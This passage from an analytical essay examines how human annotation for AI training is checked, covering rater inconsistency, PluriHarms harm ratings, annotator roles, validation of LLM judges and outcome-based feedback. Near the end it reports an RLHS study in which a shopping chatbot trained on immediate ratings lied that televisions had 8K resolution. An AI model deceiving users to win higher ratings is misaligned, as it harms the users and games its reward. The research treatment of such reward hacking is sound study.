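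The researchers looked only at inconsistent cases, so these proportions don't describe annotation in general. They also had to infer from the content what annotators were thinking. Their rules assume that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving generic content were classified as non-attitudes. But if an annotator saw the greeting beside different alternatives each time, the scores might partly reflect those alternatives.

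Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the *PluriHarms* dataset by having 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was. Ghafouri and colleagues used it for their framing test. They found seven pairs of similar prompts in it and judged three of the pairs equivalent. On those three, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize its power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

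Some people may not see the reactor prompts as equivalent, though. Their average scores were about 80 and 65, which suggests that many people thought the first was worse. The other two pairs had nearly equal averages, but 22% of people still scored the two prompts about reverse-engineering an app more than 30 points apart.

### Should inconsistent annotators be dropped?

The paper's abstract reports that removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifted average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. The appendix supports smaller figures. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 prompts when they drew only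 from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to come from adding these two counts, which gives 28 of 150.

The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Any two halves would differ on some borderline prompts, so chance probably accounts for part of the 11%. Still, a change in even one safety verdict in 20 would be worth investigating.

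A more serious problem is how the researchers measured inconsistency in this analysis. They grouped prompts by theme, calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme, and divided that by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. Suppose one annotator gives 10 to a question about how schools protect pupils' records and 90 to one about how to steal them, while another gives both 85 because both concern children's privacy. The second annotator is more consistent by this measure, although the first has read the requests more carefully.

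A filter based on this measure could keep annotators who react to the topic and drop those who notice what the user wants. This difference may also help explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings. The researchers interpret the pattern as a sign that unstable judgments tend to be permissive, but the data don't rule out the explanation that consistent annotators are reacting to the topic. The data also don't show whether filtering would improve a reward model.

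Repeating identical items is a fairer test. The paper suggests repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's work, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. As with short qualifying tests, even 20 repeats are too few for a decision about someone's job. Age, education, politics and personality hardly predicted inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it in advance.

Dropping labels makes more sense than dropping annotators. If many annotators give random scores to greetings, the developer can stop asking about greetings. If an annotator prefers the same answer three times out of four, the developer can record that weak preference as a probability of 0.75. Excluding everyone who wavers would also give more influence to people with firm opinions, who aren't necessarily better judges of a difficult question.

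### When "helpful" means different things

An annotator can pass every consistency test and still be answering a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Suppose a student tells a chatbot about failing an exam, and one answer offers a study plan while the other offers sympathy. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks the study plan, and one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive picks the sympathetic answer. Each makes the same choice every time, even if the developer swaps the answers or rewords the prompt.

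Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. One way to detect it is differential item functioning analysis, which educational testers use to find unfair exam questions. They match people from two groups on their overall scores and look for questions on which the groups still differ. A developer could similarly take two groups of annotators who agree on factual questions and check whether their ratings differ when a user is upset. A simpler method is to ask annotators what they were looking for, and interviewing ten of them in an afternoon may reveal two definitions of "helpful".

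Asking annotators about advice and comfort separately, as with labels for accuracy and tone, would also show whether they judge the answers the same way but want different things from them. If so, the developer has to decide what "helpful" should mean for this task, or whether to let the users decide.

### Whose standard counts

That choice depends on which of the roles described by Coyne the annotators have. Each role calls for different people and different checks:

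| Annotators' role | Who should do the work | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own answers and with other annotators | Majority is usually enough |
| Provide evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Compare annotators with one another | Majority is usually enough |
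| Provide evidence about community opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't use agreement or the designers' answers | Record the share who gave each answer |
| Exercise the public's authority | A random, representative sample | Don't use agreement or the designers' answers | Depends on what is fair |

OpenAI's 2022 project mostly used annotators in the first role. The researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic's project that year mostly treated annotators as a source of evidence, but its researchers also discussed hard cases with them on Slack, which Coyne says diluted the annotators' judgments with the researchers' own. OpenAI told contractors to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but did not specify whose standard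 to apply. Coyne suggests that this kind of vagueness may partly explain the low agreement in many projects, because some annotators follow company policy while others follow their own conscience.

Commercial grading methods suit projects where annotators apply a designer's judgment, because a grading firm also sets its own standard. Most of these methods also suit questions of fact, as long as the official answers are verified rather than based on the designers' opinions. For example, it is reasonable to test a nurse who checks drug doses on questions with known answers.

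The same methods would defeat the purpose of consulting the public, because a sample stops being representative once the developer removes the people who disagree with its staff. Precautions such as hiding which model wrote each answer, shuffling the order and repeating a few items are still useful here, because they don't penalize anyone's opinion.

Coyne would choose the role according to the question. Designers can set the chatbot's tone, knowledgeable people should judge a medication dose, and a community sample should say what is offensive. Representatives of the public should decide whether a model takes a stance on a political controversy, even one with a factual answer, such as who won the 2020 US election. This last case is debatable because a vote can't change which answer is true, though the public may have a legitimate say in whether a chatbot answers.

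Annotators have real authority only if the developer accepts even the decisions it dislikes. Otherwise, the developer can keep control of the outcome while telling critics that the public chose it.

### Does a common standard erase real differences?

Commercial grading treats a rater who departs from the standard as mistaken. Treating value judgments the same way could remove the information a developer needs. Suppose 30% of people find a joke about their religion cruel and 70% find it harmless. Teaching the 30% to answer like everyone else could raise agreement from 58%, the rate for two people picked at random, to 90%. The joke would hurt them as much as before, but the labels would no longer show it.

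PluriHarms gives some idea of how much raters' disagreement depends on who they are. Li and colleagues gave raters examples only for the ends of the scale, a question about the weather at 0 and a request about trafficking children at 100, and told them to use their own values in between. Raters with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, while men and more educated or liberal people tended to give lower ones.

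These traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Traits couldn't have explained much, because most of the variation was between prompts. People of the same age, education and politics can also hold different values, so the unexplained disagreement isn't all noise. The low figures still mean that a developer can't assume a demographically balanced panel will capture every important difference.

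One reply to the objection is to standardize only the description, as coffee cuppers now do when they record a coffee's acidity separately from how much they like it. Annotators could learn to agree on whether the joke relies on a stereotype and whom it targets, then judge for themselves how offensive it is. This works less well when the description contains a value judgment. Two people who disagree about whether a comment is "dehumanizing" may be disagreeing about morals, in which case a trainer who decides whether the word applies is also deciding part of the moral question.

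The other option is to keep every label. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proposes a reward model that predicts a range of possible values for each answer instead of one number. Such a model could give the joke and a plain weather forecast the same moderate average, but give the joke a much wider spread. A developer could then avoid answers that a sizable minority would hate, even if those answers have a good average.

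Keeping the full distribution of raters' answers delays the choice between values, because the chatbot still has to give a response. The distribution also includes both convictions and non-attitudes, which are answers from raters who have no real opinion. Even if the developer excludes no raters, it still needs to show them some items more than once to tell the two apart.

Different groups of voters may also want different things from a model. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which compares the traits people reward in several datasets, found broadly similar preferences for most traits. But voters on general chatbot arenas, unlike people in the other datasets, didn't appear to favor politeness, and they gave little or no reward for less harmful answers. A developer that trains only on arena votes therefore adopts those voters' priorities, however carefully it processes the labels.

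### Testing AI judges when two answers are defensible

Developers usually choose an AI judge by how often it matches human labels. This can favor the wrong judge when people think more than one label is reasonable but have to pick one. Suppose people find 60 of 100 comments clearly toxic or clearly harmless and would accept either label for the other 40. When forced to choose, they call those 40 harmless. Judge A labels all 60 clear comments correctly but calls the other 40 toxic. Judge B calls the 40 harmless but mislabels 15 of the clear ones.

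Judge B matches the human labels on 85 comments and judge A on 60, so we would choose B under the usual test. But B gave 15 labels that people would reject, and A gave none.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such tasks indeterminate. They distinguish three reasons human labels vary: people interpret the item differently, make mistakes, and resolve forced choices in different ways. They propose letting raters mark every label they consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option serves the same purpose if raters choose it whenever both answers are defensible.

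The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by the usual method performed as much as 31% worse than judges selected with the fuller labels. The problem should be small for tasks where nearly every item has one defensible answer.

For questions without a correct answer, Resnick and colleagues also recommend that the developer score a judge against each person separately and average the results, instead of comparing it with the majority. If 60% of people call a comment toxic, a judge that agrees with them scores 0.6 and one that disagrees scores 0.4. If 95% call it toxic, the scores are 0.95 and 0.05. Mistakes on clear cases therefore lower a judge's score far more than departures from a narrow majority.

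For questions with a correct answer, even this comparison can mislead. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which 90% of the human labels are right. A perfect judge would match 90% of the labels, but so would a judge that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeats all of the human mistakes and makes an equal number of its own. Only information from outside the labels can show which judge is better. An AI judge trained on similar labels may well repeat some of the human mistakes.

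### What could play the part of a price

The market and experienced dealers provided a check on the card-grading firms' grades. AI labels need a comparable check, and the most direct one is verified correctness. A developer can run code, check a proof by computer or open a cited source to see whether it supports the claim. In medicine, a biopsy or later follow-up eventually shows whether a scan was read correctly. Such checks can be slow and expensive, but a sample is often enough. If the labels are 85% accurate, a developer could estimate that accuracy to within about five percentage points by verifying 200 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong.

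A sample with verified answers can also reveal a bias that annotators share. If they picked the correct answer 95% of the time when it was longer and 75% when it was shorter, they would probably be rewarding length. Correctness is only part of quality, since a correct answer may still be confusing or rude.

A broader check is to see what happens to users later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot that could see the details of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Another language model played the customer and rated the service. Buying nothing scored 0. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed. Otherwise, it scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

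When the simulated customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction while the value of their purchases fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When the customers instead rated the chatbot after learning how the purchase had turned out, satisfaction and real value both rose, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K.

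A rating given right after the conversation depends on what the customer expects. The chatbot can raise those expectations by lying, but it can't change whether the television has 8K. Liang and colleagues also report better results in a study with human participants, though the training feedback came from simulations. Real outcomes are harder to interpret. A student may pass an exam because of the chatbot or because of a good teacher, and satisfied users may be more likely to answer a follow-up survey. Randomly assigning users to one of two versions of the chatbot, and following up with both groups equally, would reduce these problems.

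Expert review is useful when there is no quick test and the outcome may take years. The SciArena results suggest that specialists notice bad citations that the public overlooks. But experts can share annotators' habits, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have favored longer answers too. Their review is a stronger check if they do something the annotators didn't, such as reading the cited case or recalculating the dose. If they only reread the same answer for two minutes, they may favor it for its polish, as the annotators did.
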